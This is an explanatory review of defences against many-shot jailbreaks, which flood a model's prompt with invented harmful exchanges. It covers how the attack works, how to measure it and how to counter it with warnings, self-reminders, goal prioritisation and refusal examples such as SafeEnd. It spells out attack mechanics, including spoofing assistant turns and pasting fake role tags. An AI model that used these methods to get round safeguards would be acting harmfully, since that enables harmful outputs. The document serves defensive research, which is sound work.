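# Prompt modification as a defence against long-context jailbreaks: effectiveness and limits

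## What is a long-context jailbreak, and where can a defence change the prompt?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A long-context jailbreak relies on length. The attacker fills the input with text, typically hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real request at the end. One defence is prompt modification, in which the system around the model adds, removes or rewrites text in the input (the prompt) before the model answers. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that one such change cut an attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the attack does to a model and what the testers counted as a success.

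### How a conversation reaches the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once. OpenAI tells developers that the model's own output also counts towards the total. According to Anthropic, a window held around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and some held a million or more by April 2024. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a million tokens as the standard size for recent Claude models. *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, also from Anthropic, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages in a single request.

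A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a developer guide from a company that distributes open models, explains that software joins the messages and inserts special markers to show which text comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant (the model itself). These markers, or role tags, vary between models, even between two built on the same base. The model's own earlier answers are therefore tokens in the same sequence, as is any text that somebody else has put between assistant tags.

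Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it on conversations. Most safety training happens in this second stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model example answers to imitate, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards those that people, or a second model used in their place, would prefer. Both methods change the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine how it responds.

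In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains a dozen film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then one more review without a label, the model will usually supply the label, even though nobody trained it for that particular task. Anthropic describes many-shot jailbreaking as a special case of in-context learning.

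### Many-shot jailbreaking

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues named the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and measured how its effectiveness grows with prompt length. A shot is one question-and-answer example in the prompt. Other researchers had already tried the attack with a handful of shots, all that older context windows could hold, but a safety-trained model generally still refuses at that length. With hundreds of shots, the repeated pattern of harmful questions followed by helpful answers overrides the training.

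Anil and colleagues summarise the attack on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, as not working at all with 5 shots and working consistently with 256. Their detailed figures for malicious requests, which stop at 205 shots, show less uniform success. At 205 shots, the model gave harmful answers to 73% of requests for deceptive content, 68% of those for discriminatory content, 57% of those about illegal or regulated goods and 39% of those for violent or hateful material. At 8 shots, the rate was below 2% in every category. It rose gradually in between, and for deception it went from 18% at 32 shots to 37% at 64 and 51% at 128. The longest attacks ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, with no sign of the success rate levelling off.

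The attack also worked on other companies' models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B all adopted the unwanted behaviour at around 128 shots on a yes-or-no test of malign personality traits, which is an easier target than getting a model to write out dangerous instructions. A separate part of the team, using its own code, also ran the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots it succeeded on 31% of them, compared with 2% for the best technique that HarmBench's creators had reported against Claude 2.0. All these models are now generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the shape of the trend is more likely to hold.

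Anil and colleagues suspected that repetition overcomes safety training through ordinary in-context learning. To check, they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six question-answering tests unrelated to safety, and its performance improved along the same kind of curve as the attack's. They also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which one component averages the information from all the shots. As shots accumulate, the average stabilises and the attack's expected success approaches its limit along the same kind of curve. These results don't prove that the attack and in-context learning share a mechanism, and the researchers left testing this to later work. If they do share one, a developer who removed the vulnerability at its root might also remove the model's ability to learn from harmless examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned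 faster from context and so needed fewer shots to jailbreak.

Compliant examples are the best-measured form of long attack, but other kinds of long text may matter too. Experiments in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) suggest that long harmless filler can also weaken refusals.

### Two ways to measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers, as decided by a judge, which is usually another model. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labelled examples and had it sort responses into refusals and harmful answers. Its decisions matched the human labels in about 98% of 2,000 cases. Luo and Han (2026) say in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that cruder judges, such as a search for refusal phrases, make frequent mistakes.

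The number of attempts matters at least as much. Luo and Han sent harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to an older open model called Vicuna, and counted a request as answered if any one attempt got through. The success rate rose from 58% with 5 attempts per request to 98% with 80. A success rate therefore means little unless the judge and the number of attempts are reported with it.

A success rate also hides whatever happens near zero. If a model refuses every test request, the rate is 0% whether the next few shots would break it or it is nowhere near breaking. Anil and colleagues therefore relied on a second measure, the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. They took a harmful answer written in advance, had the model calculate how probable that exact answer was after a given set of shots and the final question, and took the negative of the logarithm:

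NLL = −log P(harmful answer | shots, question)

A probability of one in two gives a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8. A lower NLL for a harmful answer means a stronger attack. The researchers averaged the NLL over many questions.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) values are comparable only within one set of questions. The probabilities of an answer's tokens multiply, so the NLL of a full written answer runs to several hundred, while that of a bare "yes" can be well below 1. NLL also covers only one wording of the harmful answer, though a jailbroken model could phrase it in many other ways. It is a very good measure of whether an attack is getting stronger, but a much weaker measure of how often the attack would succeed.

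### The power law, with its intercept and slope

When Anil and colleagues plotted this measure against the number of shots, the points followed a power law:

NLL = C n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of shots, C sets how high the curve starts, a sets how quickly it falls, and K is the floor it approaches. When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − a log n, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. C determines the line's intercept, or starting height, and a determines how steeply it falls. The researchers interpret the intercept as the model's resistance when the prompt contains no examples. This is an approximation, because a logarithmic axis has no zero and C is the value at one shot.

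A defence can change either number, and the choice matters more than it first appears. With the invented values K = 0, C = 8 and a = 0.5, the NLL is 8 divided by the square root of n, so it is 4 after 4 shots, 2 after 16 and 1 after 64. Suppose the attacker needs to lower the NLL to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%.

Suppose a defence doubles C to 16. The square root of n then has to reach 16, so the attacker needs 256 shots instead of 64. If another defence leaves C at 8 but halves a to 0.25, the fourth root of n has to reach 8, which takes 4,096 shots. At an assumed 250 tokens per shot, 256 shots take up 64,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window, while 4,096 shots take up slightly more than a million and would not fit. If the slope were zero, extra shots would not help the attacker. A high enough floor would also prevent the attacker from reaching the target.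 If K were 2 in this example, no number of shots would bring the measure down to 1.

Real curves come from fits to tens or hundreds of shots, and anything they imply about thousands is a forecast.

### Why safety training did not settle the matter

Anil and colleagues used the curve to examine how training affects the attack. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept but left the slope unchanged. The trained model was less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained no shots, but each additional shot weakened its resistance as fast as before.

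Anthropic then trained the model on the attack itself. In the supervised version, the model learned from harmless responses to many-shot prompts of up to ten shots, and was tested with up to thirty. It learned to give harmless answers whether or not harmless examples preceded the question, but adding harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely, at much the same rate as before. A reinforcement-learning version, run on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, had the same outcome. Anthropic concluded that this kind of fine-tuning only delayed the jailbreak.

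Delaying the attack is still useful, because every model has a finite context window and the attack may not fit inside it if the intercept is high enough. Anil and colleagues accepted that this might be enough for models in commercial use, but objected that an attacker can combine many shots with another jailbreak, which lowers the intercept again. In the invented example, doubling C made the attacker supply four times as many shots, and a second technique that halved C would cancel that increase. Anil and colleagues wanted a defence that flattens the slope or raises the floor. Nothing they tried in training had done either, although later fine-tuning experiments did flatten the slope.

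This led the researchers to try changing the prompt. If a model keeps following patterns in its input no matter how its developer trains it, the developer can still change the input.

### Who can write the false turns

The basic attack depends on inventing assistant turns, which some users can do more easily than others. A developer who calls a model directly does so through an API, an interface for requests from other software, and usually sends the whole conversation each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. OpenAI also lets developers supply past turns, and its *Create a conversation* describes messages with the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model". There are good reasons to allow this, such as restoring a saved conversation or showing the model the style of answer wanted. Newer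 Claude models reject a conversation that ends with an assistant message, which the model would have to continue, but they still accept invented turns earlier in the conversation.

Someone using a chat page usually can't write the model's side of the conversation, because the page keeps the record and accepts only the user's messages. Anil and colleagues noted that the plain form of the attack therefore needs API access. A user can still paste an imitation dialogue into one long message, and if the system fails to strip role tags from that text, the model may treat the imitation as real earlier turns. Genuine tags may not be necessary. When the researchers translated the tags into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the curve's intercept shifted but its slope hardly changed.

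Where a defence has to run also depends on who the attacker is. A company with a customer-service chatbot can put warnings and filters in its own software, and they will apply to everyone who uses the bot. But a developer who is the attacker would leave those protections out, so only the model's provider can defend against that developer, on its own side of the API.

### Four places to intervene

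Surveys classify the jailbreak defences that act between user and model in slightly different ways. Luo and Han separate an "input guard", which blocks harmful inputs, from "input modification", which transforms them. *SoK* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences, separates detection from processing in much the same way, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts screening and rewriting in one category. For long attacks, it makes sense to distinguish four kinds of intervention, because they leave the model with very different inputs. A request might meet them in the following order, though a system can use any one alone and the order is partly a matter of choice.

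Checking a prompt's length takes the least computation, since it needs only a token count. A provider can refuse inputs above some limit or cut off the excess. Anthropic called a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but preferred to find another solution because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Existing limits can be too high to stop these attacks. Anthropic tells developers that its API rejects prompts that exceed the context window, but a window of a million tokens is about fourteen times as long as the longest attacks in the 2024 experiments.

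Next, an input filter reads the text and can block or flag it, but does not change it. Some filters are classifiers trained to recognise attacks. Others are statistical, such as perplexity filters, which detect text to which a language model assigns low probability.

The third option is to remove or rewrite part of the input. Input sanitisation, which strips role tags out of user-supplied text, targets many-shot attacks most directly. It has to run before the system adds its own tags, or it would strip those too. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six input-side defences, covers broader methods: erasing parts of the input and checking what remains, masking words and having a model fill them in, and paraphrasing the whole request. These methods all change what the user sent, which helps when the lost text was an attack but does harm when it was legitimate content such as a contract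 or source code.

Adding text is the last step before the prompt reaches the model. Anil and colleagues tried two forms. Their Cautionary Warning Defence puts a warning to the model before and after the user's input, which contains the shots and the final question. The In-Context Defence, which other researchers had proposed earlier, puts examples of refused harmful questions before the input. Both leave all of the attacker's shots in the prompt, so a few added sentences or refusals have to outweigh them.

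## How much does a warning around the prompt help?

The Cautionary Warning Defence produced the fall from 61% to 2%. That result comes from one experiment, which Anil and colleagues describe in two paragraphs of their paper and a short appendix. They meant it as a preliminary check on whether any change to the prompt could stop a many-shot attack, before anyone measured the downsides of such a defence for users.

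### The experiment on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues picked 256 harmful questions from a collection of about 10,000 that a model without safety training had written for them, covering every category of malicious request in the collection. They put many-shot attacks of 8 to 205 shots in front of the questions and sent the resulting prompts to Claude 2.0 with no defence, with the In-Context Defence, and with the Cautionary Warning Defence. The judge from their main experiments then graded the responses.

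For the In-Context Defence, the researchers recorded Claude 2.0's refusals to 20 other harmful questions, checked them by hand and placed the 20 question-and-refusal pairs before the attack. They hoped this pattern of refusal would offset the attack's pattern of compliance. They used the same 20 pairs at every attack length.

The Cautionary Warning Defence opens with a paragraph telling the model that the coming question may or may not be an attempt to trick it into going against its core values. The paragraph asks the model to reflect before answering and allows it to refuse, but adds that the question may be harmless, so the model should weigh the intent carefully. The defence closes with a one-line warning in brackets: "Remember, only reply if it does not conflict with your principles."

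This defence is milder than its name suggests. Neither text tells the model to refuse, lists forbidden topics or mentions invented dialogue. The opening paragraph warns about one tricky question, but the attack works through the couple of hundred answers that come before that question. Both texts appeal to "core values" or "principles" without stating any, so they depend on whatever values the model learned in training.

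Anil and colleagues report that, in the deception category, 205-shot attacks succeeded on 61% of requests with no defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warnings. The refusals lowered the success rate slightly at every attack length, and the warnings kept it low throughout. The shortest attacks are a weak test of either defence, because Claude 2.0 refused almost everything at 8 shots even without one.

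### What the 2% can support

Five successes in 256 questions would give a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 4.5%. But if the 2% covers only deception, it comes from fewer questions, and Anil and colleagues don't say how many. If the questions were split evenly across four categories, there would be 64 on deception. One success in 64 also rounds to 2%, but with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 8.3%.

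The deception label may be a mistake. In the main experiment, attacks with 205 shots succeeded on 73% of deception requests and averaged 59% across the four categories, which is much closer to 61%. Also, no whole number of successes out of 64 rounds to 54%, but 138 out of 256 does. These are only hints, since the questions may not have been divided evenly among the categories, but they make it more likely that the figures describe the whole sample. If so, the narrower interval is the right one.

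Sampling error can't explain a drop from 61% to 2% on either reading. But with 256 questions in each condition, chance could produce the seven-point gap between no defence and the refusals, although the small reductions at other attack lengths make this somewhat less likely.

The judge also makes errors, at a rate of about 2%, which is as large as the measured success rate. If it mislabelled 2% of refusals as harmful, it would report about five successes in 256 even if Claude 2.0 had refused every request. It could also miss harmful answers. A warned model might begin with a caution and then give part of the harmful answer, and the judge might label this a refusal because it counts pushing back as refusal. Anil and colleagues report only an overall accuracy, so there is no way to correct for either error. The evidence supports an estimate little more precise than a success rate in the low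 single digits.

The researchers measured success rates under the warnings but not the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the bigger gap in the evidence on longer attacks. A success rate that stays near zero up to 205 shots could mean the warnings raised the NLL curve's intercept, flattened its slope or lifted its floor.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that a 2% success rate corresponds to an NLL of 3.9 at 205 shots, that the floor K is zero, and that an attacker would be satisfied with 10%, an NLL of 2.3. With slope a, the attacker then needs this many shots:

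n = 205 × (3.9 / 2.3)^(1/a)

If the slope is 0.5, the attacker needs about 590 shots. At roughly 340 tokens per shot, as in the study's longest attacks, that is about 200,000 tokens, which fits easily into a million-token context window. If the slope is 0.1, the attacker needs about 40,000 shots, or nearly 14 million tokens. Both slopes are invented, but compatible with the published 2%.

The tests were also fairly easy. Anil and colleagues don't report testing the warnings against attacks designed to get around them, or against many-shot attacks combined with a second jailbreak. They left measuring the warnings' effect on ordinary requests to future work.

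### Wording and position changed together

The comparison between warnings and refusals has a design problem, because the warnings appeared at both ends of the input and the refusals only at the start. In the longest attack, 205 harmful examples separated the refusals from the final question, while the closing warning was the last thing in the prompt before the model answered. The gap between 54% and 2% could therefore come from the warnings' content, their position, or both.

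To separate these, the researchers would have needed to test each warning alone and try the refusals at the end. Position probably matters a good deal, since Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that a refusal example worked far better after the harmful question than before the attack.

The closing warning might also have worked partly by interrupting the pattern. In the attack, an answer immediately follows every earlier question, but the defended prompt has a bracketed remark after the final question. Perhaps any remark there would have weakened the attack a little. There is some evidence against this. When Anil and colleagues changed the format of the dialogue in other experiments, the attack became, if anything, stronger. But those changes applied to every shot, so the pattern stayed intact. Replacing the closing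 warning with a neutral sentence would have tested the idea directly. A developer who copies the defence should keep both warnings, because nobody has shown which one weakened the attack.

### The public summary describes a different kind of system

In Anthropic's public summary of the study, Anil and colleagues say they had more success with methods involving "classification and modification" of the prompt, and they attribute the fall from 61% to 2% to one such technique. A reader would reasonably assume that a classifier picked out suspicious prompts and the system then changed only those.

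In the paper's experiment, the researchers put the warnings around the test prompts without first deciding which ones looked like attacks. The only classifier was the judge, which graded the answers afterwards.

The summary compares these methods with Anthropic's handling of election questions, where a system identifies relevant queries and adds context to them. Anthropic may have been using something similar against many-shot attacks by April 2024, since the summary mentions mitigations already in place but does not describe them. If so, the 2% does not measure how well that system worked. A classifier that chose which prompts received warnings would miss some attacks, which would then reach the model without one. If it caught 90% of attacks, and the published success rates of 2% with a warning and 61% without one still held, the overall success rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 61%, or about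 8%. A plausible reason to want a classifier is that most ordinary prompts would reach the model without a warning.

### Self-reminders

Wrapping a prompt in cautions predates the Cautionary Warning Defence. In the conference version of their paper, Anil and colleagues call their defence "closely related" to the self-reminder. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put an instruction before the user's query that told the model to be a responsible ChatGPT, avoid harmful or misleading content and answer responsibly. They repeated most of this in a sentence after the query.

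Researchers borrowed the idea of putting a warning around the prompt from psychology, where reminders help people keep to an intention. They had also noticed that many jailbreaks tell the model it is now in some unrestricted mode. They reasoned that surrounding the user's text with a description of the model as responsible might make it harder for that text to redefine the model.

To test this, Xie and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from a public website and kept the 58 that worked on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. They combined each with 10 malicious instructions to make 580 test cases. Self-reminders cut the average jailbreak success rate from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT, from 20% to 5% on GPT-4, and from 14% to 5% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, whose developers had put little emphasis on values in its training, the rate fell only from 87% to 70%. Xie and colleagues concluded that a reminder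 helps only when the model has already learned the relevant values. The Cautionary Warning Defence probably has the same weakness, since it refers to principles without stating them.

Self-reminders worked less well against requests for misinformation than against openly toxic ones. They were also less effective against jailbreaks that gave very detailed instructions or told the model in advance not to answer with the caution a reminder encourages.

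These results support the general idea of adding text around a query, but the attacks tested were not long-context ones. All but one of the 58 prompts asked the model to play a character exempt from the usual rules. They were hundreds of words long, not tens of thousands of tokens, and mostly tried to persuade the model to ignore its rules. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a reminder works as the number of harmful examples grows.

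Later studies have used "self-reminder" for slightly different prompts. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) lists only a closing sentence, and its version for Mistral 7B calls that model ChatGPT. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, keeps both the opening and closing halves but also uses the name ChatGPT. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) replaces "ChatGPT" with "AI" and moves the opening half into the system prompt. The wrong name may make no difference, but when a new defence beats "self-reminders" in a comparison, it is worth checking which version was tested.

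### Goal prioritisation

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) thought that self-reminders stress safety but leave out an important instruction about what the model should do when safety conflicts with being helpful. Many jailbreaks exploit that conflict.

Their prompt instructs the model to refuse if an answer could be unsafe, and otherwise to help as fully as it can. It then gives two worked examples, one with a harmless question that the assistant answers and one with a harmful question that it refuses. In each, the assistant writes a short passage of "internal thoughts" about whether answering would break the rule, and then gives its final response. The model is meant to copy this format, and a developer can hide the thoughts from the user.

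Zhang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions to make 1,000 test cases. A trained classifier that was about 96% accurate judged the answers. The researchers also tested self-reminders on the same cases. The table gives the average attack success rates for five of the seven models they used.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
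| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

Self-reminders cut ChatGPT's rate to 28% here, compared with 19% in the tests by Xie and colleagues, although the starting rates were almost the same. The two teams used different jailbreaks, judges and model versions, so a nine-point difference is not surprising. Goal prioritisation did better than the reminder on every model in the table, and it helped the larger Vicuna model much more than the smaller one. An attack adapted to this defence raised ChatGPT's rate from 3.6% to 7.8%.

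Zhang and colleagues tested eight types of attack, but not many-shot jailbreaking. Chen and colleagues tried goal prioritisation against many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests, and it hardly helped. The attacks' success rate fell from 63.5% to 52.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 39.5% to 31.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 10.2% to 9.3% on GPT-4o.

There are two reasons to be cautious about those numbers. Chen and colleagues describe goal prioritisation as generating five candidate responses and ranking them, which is not how the method of Zhang and colleagues works, so they may have tested a different method under the same name. They also report the 63.5% for 32 shots in their table of results but for 64 shots in their discussion of longer attacks. Even so, the contrast with the fall from 66.4% to 3.6% on ChatGPT is large enough to cast doubt on whether a safety prompt that stops role-play jailbreaks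 will also stop many-shot ones.

### No replication found on newer models

A brief search for the Cautionary Warning Defence by name found no replication from 2025 or 2026 on a newer model, though one may exist under another name. The closest follow-up by a member of the original team is *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), which studied fine-tuning and input sanitisation. Chen and colleagues compared their own defence with refusal examples, a perplexity filter and goal prioritisation, but not with the warning.

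The warning's effect on today's models is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger models such as GPT-4 could be vulnerable to a wider range of jailbreaks but were also easier to steer towards safety with a prompt, and they attributed both to better instruction-following. The easier steering would favour a warning, but larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also picked up the attacker's pattern from fewer shots, which would favour the attack. Many-shot attacks succeeded on only about 10% of HarmBench requests to two later models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when they were undefended, so a warning could have lowered the rate by at most about ten points.

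A replication would not be difficult, because Anil and colleagues published both warnings in full. Anyone with API access could test them separately or replace the closing one with a neutral sentence. On an open model, researchers can calculate the probability of any answer, so they could also measure the NLL and check whether a warning changes the slope.

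## Can examples of refusal cancel examples of compliance?

A many-shot attack works through examples, so an obvious defence is to give the model examples of the opposite behaviour. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of example in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Their attack, a forerunner of many-shot jailbreaking with fewer examples, put up to 20 harmful questions with compliant answers before the real request. Their In-Context Defence put harmful questions with refusals there instead.

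Wei and colleagues put the same one or two pairs in front of every user's input. This was enough against some jailbreaks that contain no examples. In one such attack, the attacker adds a string of characters optimised on other models, and two refusals cut the success rate on Vicuna 7B from 60% to 4%. In another, a second model keeps rewriting the request, and the rate on Vicuna fell only from 59% to 48%.

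### Why a few refusals can be outweighed

Wei and colleagues explain the defence by treating a model as a mixture of two probability distributions, one that produces harmful answers and one that produces safe ones:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

Safety training makes λ, the weight of the harmful distribution, very small. Each compliant example in the prompt is more probable under the harmful distribution, so it shifts weight towards it, and each refusal shifts weight back. Suppose λ is 0.001 and every example changes the odds by a factor of e, about 2.7. The theorem then guarantees that 11 compliant examples are enough to bring the model's risk within 0.05 of the harmful distribution's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For refusals, 4 are enough to bring it equally close to the safe distribution's, because a safety-trained model starts near it.

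That looks encouraging for the defender, but the theorem only covers prompts in which all the examples point the same way. If the same assumptions hold for a prompt with h compliant examples and r refusals, the odds in favour of the harmful distribution are:

λ / (1 − λ) × e^(h − r)

Each refusal now cancels one compliant example. Without refusals, the attacker reaches even odds with 7 examples, and 20 refusals raise that to 27. An attack with 205 examples would still overwhelm them.

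Wei and colleagues also tested the two methods in the same prompt on Vicuna 7B, placing the refusals before the attacker's examples. The table gives the attack success rates on AdvBench, a public set of about 500 harmful requests.

| Refusals | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

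Judging by the undefended rates, 59% is roughly what an attack with seven examples would have achieved. The first refusal therefore offset about three of the ten harmful examples, but the second offset less than one more. This fits the weak effect that Anil and colleagues saw when they placed 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples. A defender could try to match the attacker's examples one for one, but only by adding tens of thousands of tokens to a prompt.

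Wei and colleagues mentioned another option, which they did not test: putting the refusals after the existing conversation.

### SafeEnd puts one refusal last

Chen and colleagues tested that placement in 2026. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds a single harmful question and a refusal after the user's request. The question is how to bypass system security checks, and the refusal is "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." They used the same pair for every model, attack and request.

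The pair comes from *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to repair models that had lost their safety training through further fine-tuning. From 256 harmful questions with refusals, the researchers selected the pair that, when used for training, best restored a model's original behaviour without erasing what it had learned for its new task. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten passes of training on the single pair reduced that share to zero. Because the pair was selected for changing a model's weights, it may not be a good choice for a prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report trying any other refusal, so it's unclear how much the wording matters.

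They tested SafeEnd against many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests, with a safety classifier called LlamaGuard-3 as the judge. Their version of the In-Context Defence inserted ten refusals. These are the success rates they report for 32 shots:

| Model | No defence | In-Context Defence | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
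| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

SafeEnd also did better than two methods that fine-tune the model on safety conversations, which left attack success rates of 28.0% and 25.0% on Llama and 16.5% and 14.5% on Qwen. PANDAS, a strengthened many-shot attack, succeeded on 96.0% of AdvBench requests to Llama without a defence and on 4.9% with SafeEnd. The large reductions were all on the two small open models. SafeEnd lowered success rates by about six points on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the rates were already low without a defence.

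The attack's success depended mostly on where the refusal was placed. On Llama, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the same pair at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the attacker's examples and 4.2% with it at the end. Moving one refusal from the start to the end therefore lowered the rate by about 54 points, while the ten refusals in the In-Context Defence left it at 55.0%, only three points lower than one refusal at the start. The refusals differed between the two tests, but that can hardly explain such a gap. The pattern was the same on AdvBench, with success rates of 69.0% at the start, 51.2% in the middle and 4.5% at the end.

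Chen and colleagues then lengthened the attack from 32 to 256 shots. SafeEnd kept the success rate at or below about 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3. Without it, the rate at 256 shots reached 10.7% on Gemini and 12.1% on DeepSeek. If the fixed refusal only cancelled a fixed number of examples, it should have become less effective as the attack grew, but it did not. The prompts were fairly short, though. Chen and colleagues list averages of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens for various models, compared with nearly 70,000 in the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

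These longer runs also contradict the main results. The main table gives Qwen's undefended rate as 39.5% at 32 shots, but in the longer runs it was 22.0% at 32 shots and reached 39.5% only at the top of the range. Chen and colleagues also assign Llama's 63.5% to two different attack lengths, and that figure was Llama's peak. The main table probably reports each model's worst result under the wrong attack length. A fall from 22.0% to 3.5% would still be large, but the published 32-shot figures for Qwen need this caveat.

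### The theory: examples as small training updates

Chen and colleagues designed SafeEnd around a theory of why many-shot attacks work. The theory starts from a mathematical identity in *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025). A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer first mixes in information from other tokens, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W.

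Call the attention layer's output for a token a when there is no context, and a + d when there is some. With context, the next layer calculates W(a + d). It would produce exactly the same result from a alone if its weights were W + ΔW, where:

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because ΔW multiplied by a equals W d. With single numbers instead of lists, suppose W is 3, a is 2 and d is 2. The layer calculates 3 × (2 + 2) = 12. Adding a ΔW of 3 to the weight gives 6, and 6 × 2 is also 12. The model's real weights never change, and the equivalent change is different for each token, but the identity allows a precise comparison between reading a context and updating weights.

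Chen and colleagues take the comparison further and treat each harmful example in the prompt as a small step of training on that example. On this view, a long attack amounts to fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, with an effect that lasts only as long as the prompt. They argue that this shifts the model's internal representation of the final request out of the region that normally leads to a refusal.

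They looked for this drift in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made a two-dimensional map of the models' internal representations of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, which formed separate regions, and then plotted the representation at the last token of an attacked prompt. With one harmful example, it lay in the harmful region. It moved steadily across the map with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 it was on the harmless side. This is decent evidence that the examples have a cumulative effect inside the model, although it doesn't show that the effect works like training.

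The last step explains the defence. If a harmful example is a training step in one direction, a refusal is a step in the opposite direction, and the two add up:

total shift ≈ shift from the harmful examples + shift from the refusal

One refusal can supposedly offset many harmful examples because safety training has gathered the responses to all kinds of harmful questions into one compact region. A refusal would push strongly towards that region, while harmful examples would push weakly in scattered directions. Zhang, He and colleagues found something similar in training, where the updates from safety examples lay in a few directions nearly opposite to those from harmful examples. Chen and colleagues report no such measurement for examples in a prompt, and they don't plot where the representation moves once the refusal is added.

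### The refusal comes too late to change the request

The formula for the total shift has a basic problem. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that in models of this type, a token's internal state holds information only about that token and the ones before it. SafeEnd's refusal comes after the request, so it adds exactly zero to the shift at the request's tokens.

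The effect must therefore arise in later tokens: those of the refusal itself, any role tags after it, and the answer as the model produces it. All of these can draw on the attack, the request and the refusal together. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues make this plausible. When they removed the special markers that normally follow a user's request, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B. In the models they studied, the internal state at the end of the request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while the state at the end of the markers mainly reflected whether the model was going to refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the second signal and left the first largely intact. A defence could restore refusals by strengthening the second signal, without changing how the model represents the request.

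The comparison with training is also weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of added weight changes can be rewritten as gradient descent, the standard training procedure, so this form alone is little evidence of a likeness to training. They showed an exact match with training on a task only for a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights, and their experiments used networks trained on linear regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity but leaves models trained on language to future work.

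Chen and colleagues assume the link they need to prove when they define the representation under attack as the one that a training step on the harmful examples would produce. Their formula also divides by the number of examples. If all the examples pushed equally hard in the same direction, 256 of them would move the representation no further than one, unless the size of the training step grew with the length of the prompt. As written, the theory therefore doesn't explain why longer attacks are stronger, which is what it was meant to do.

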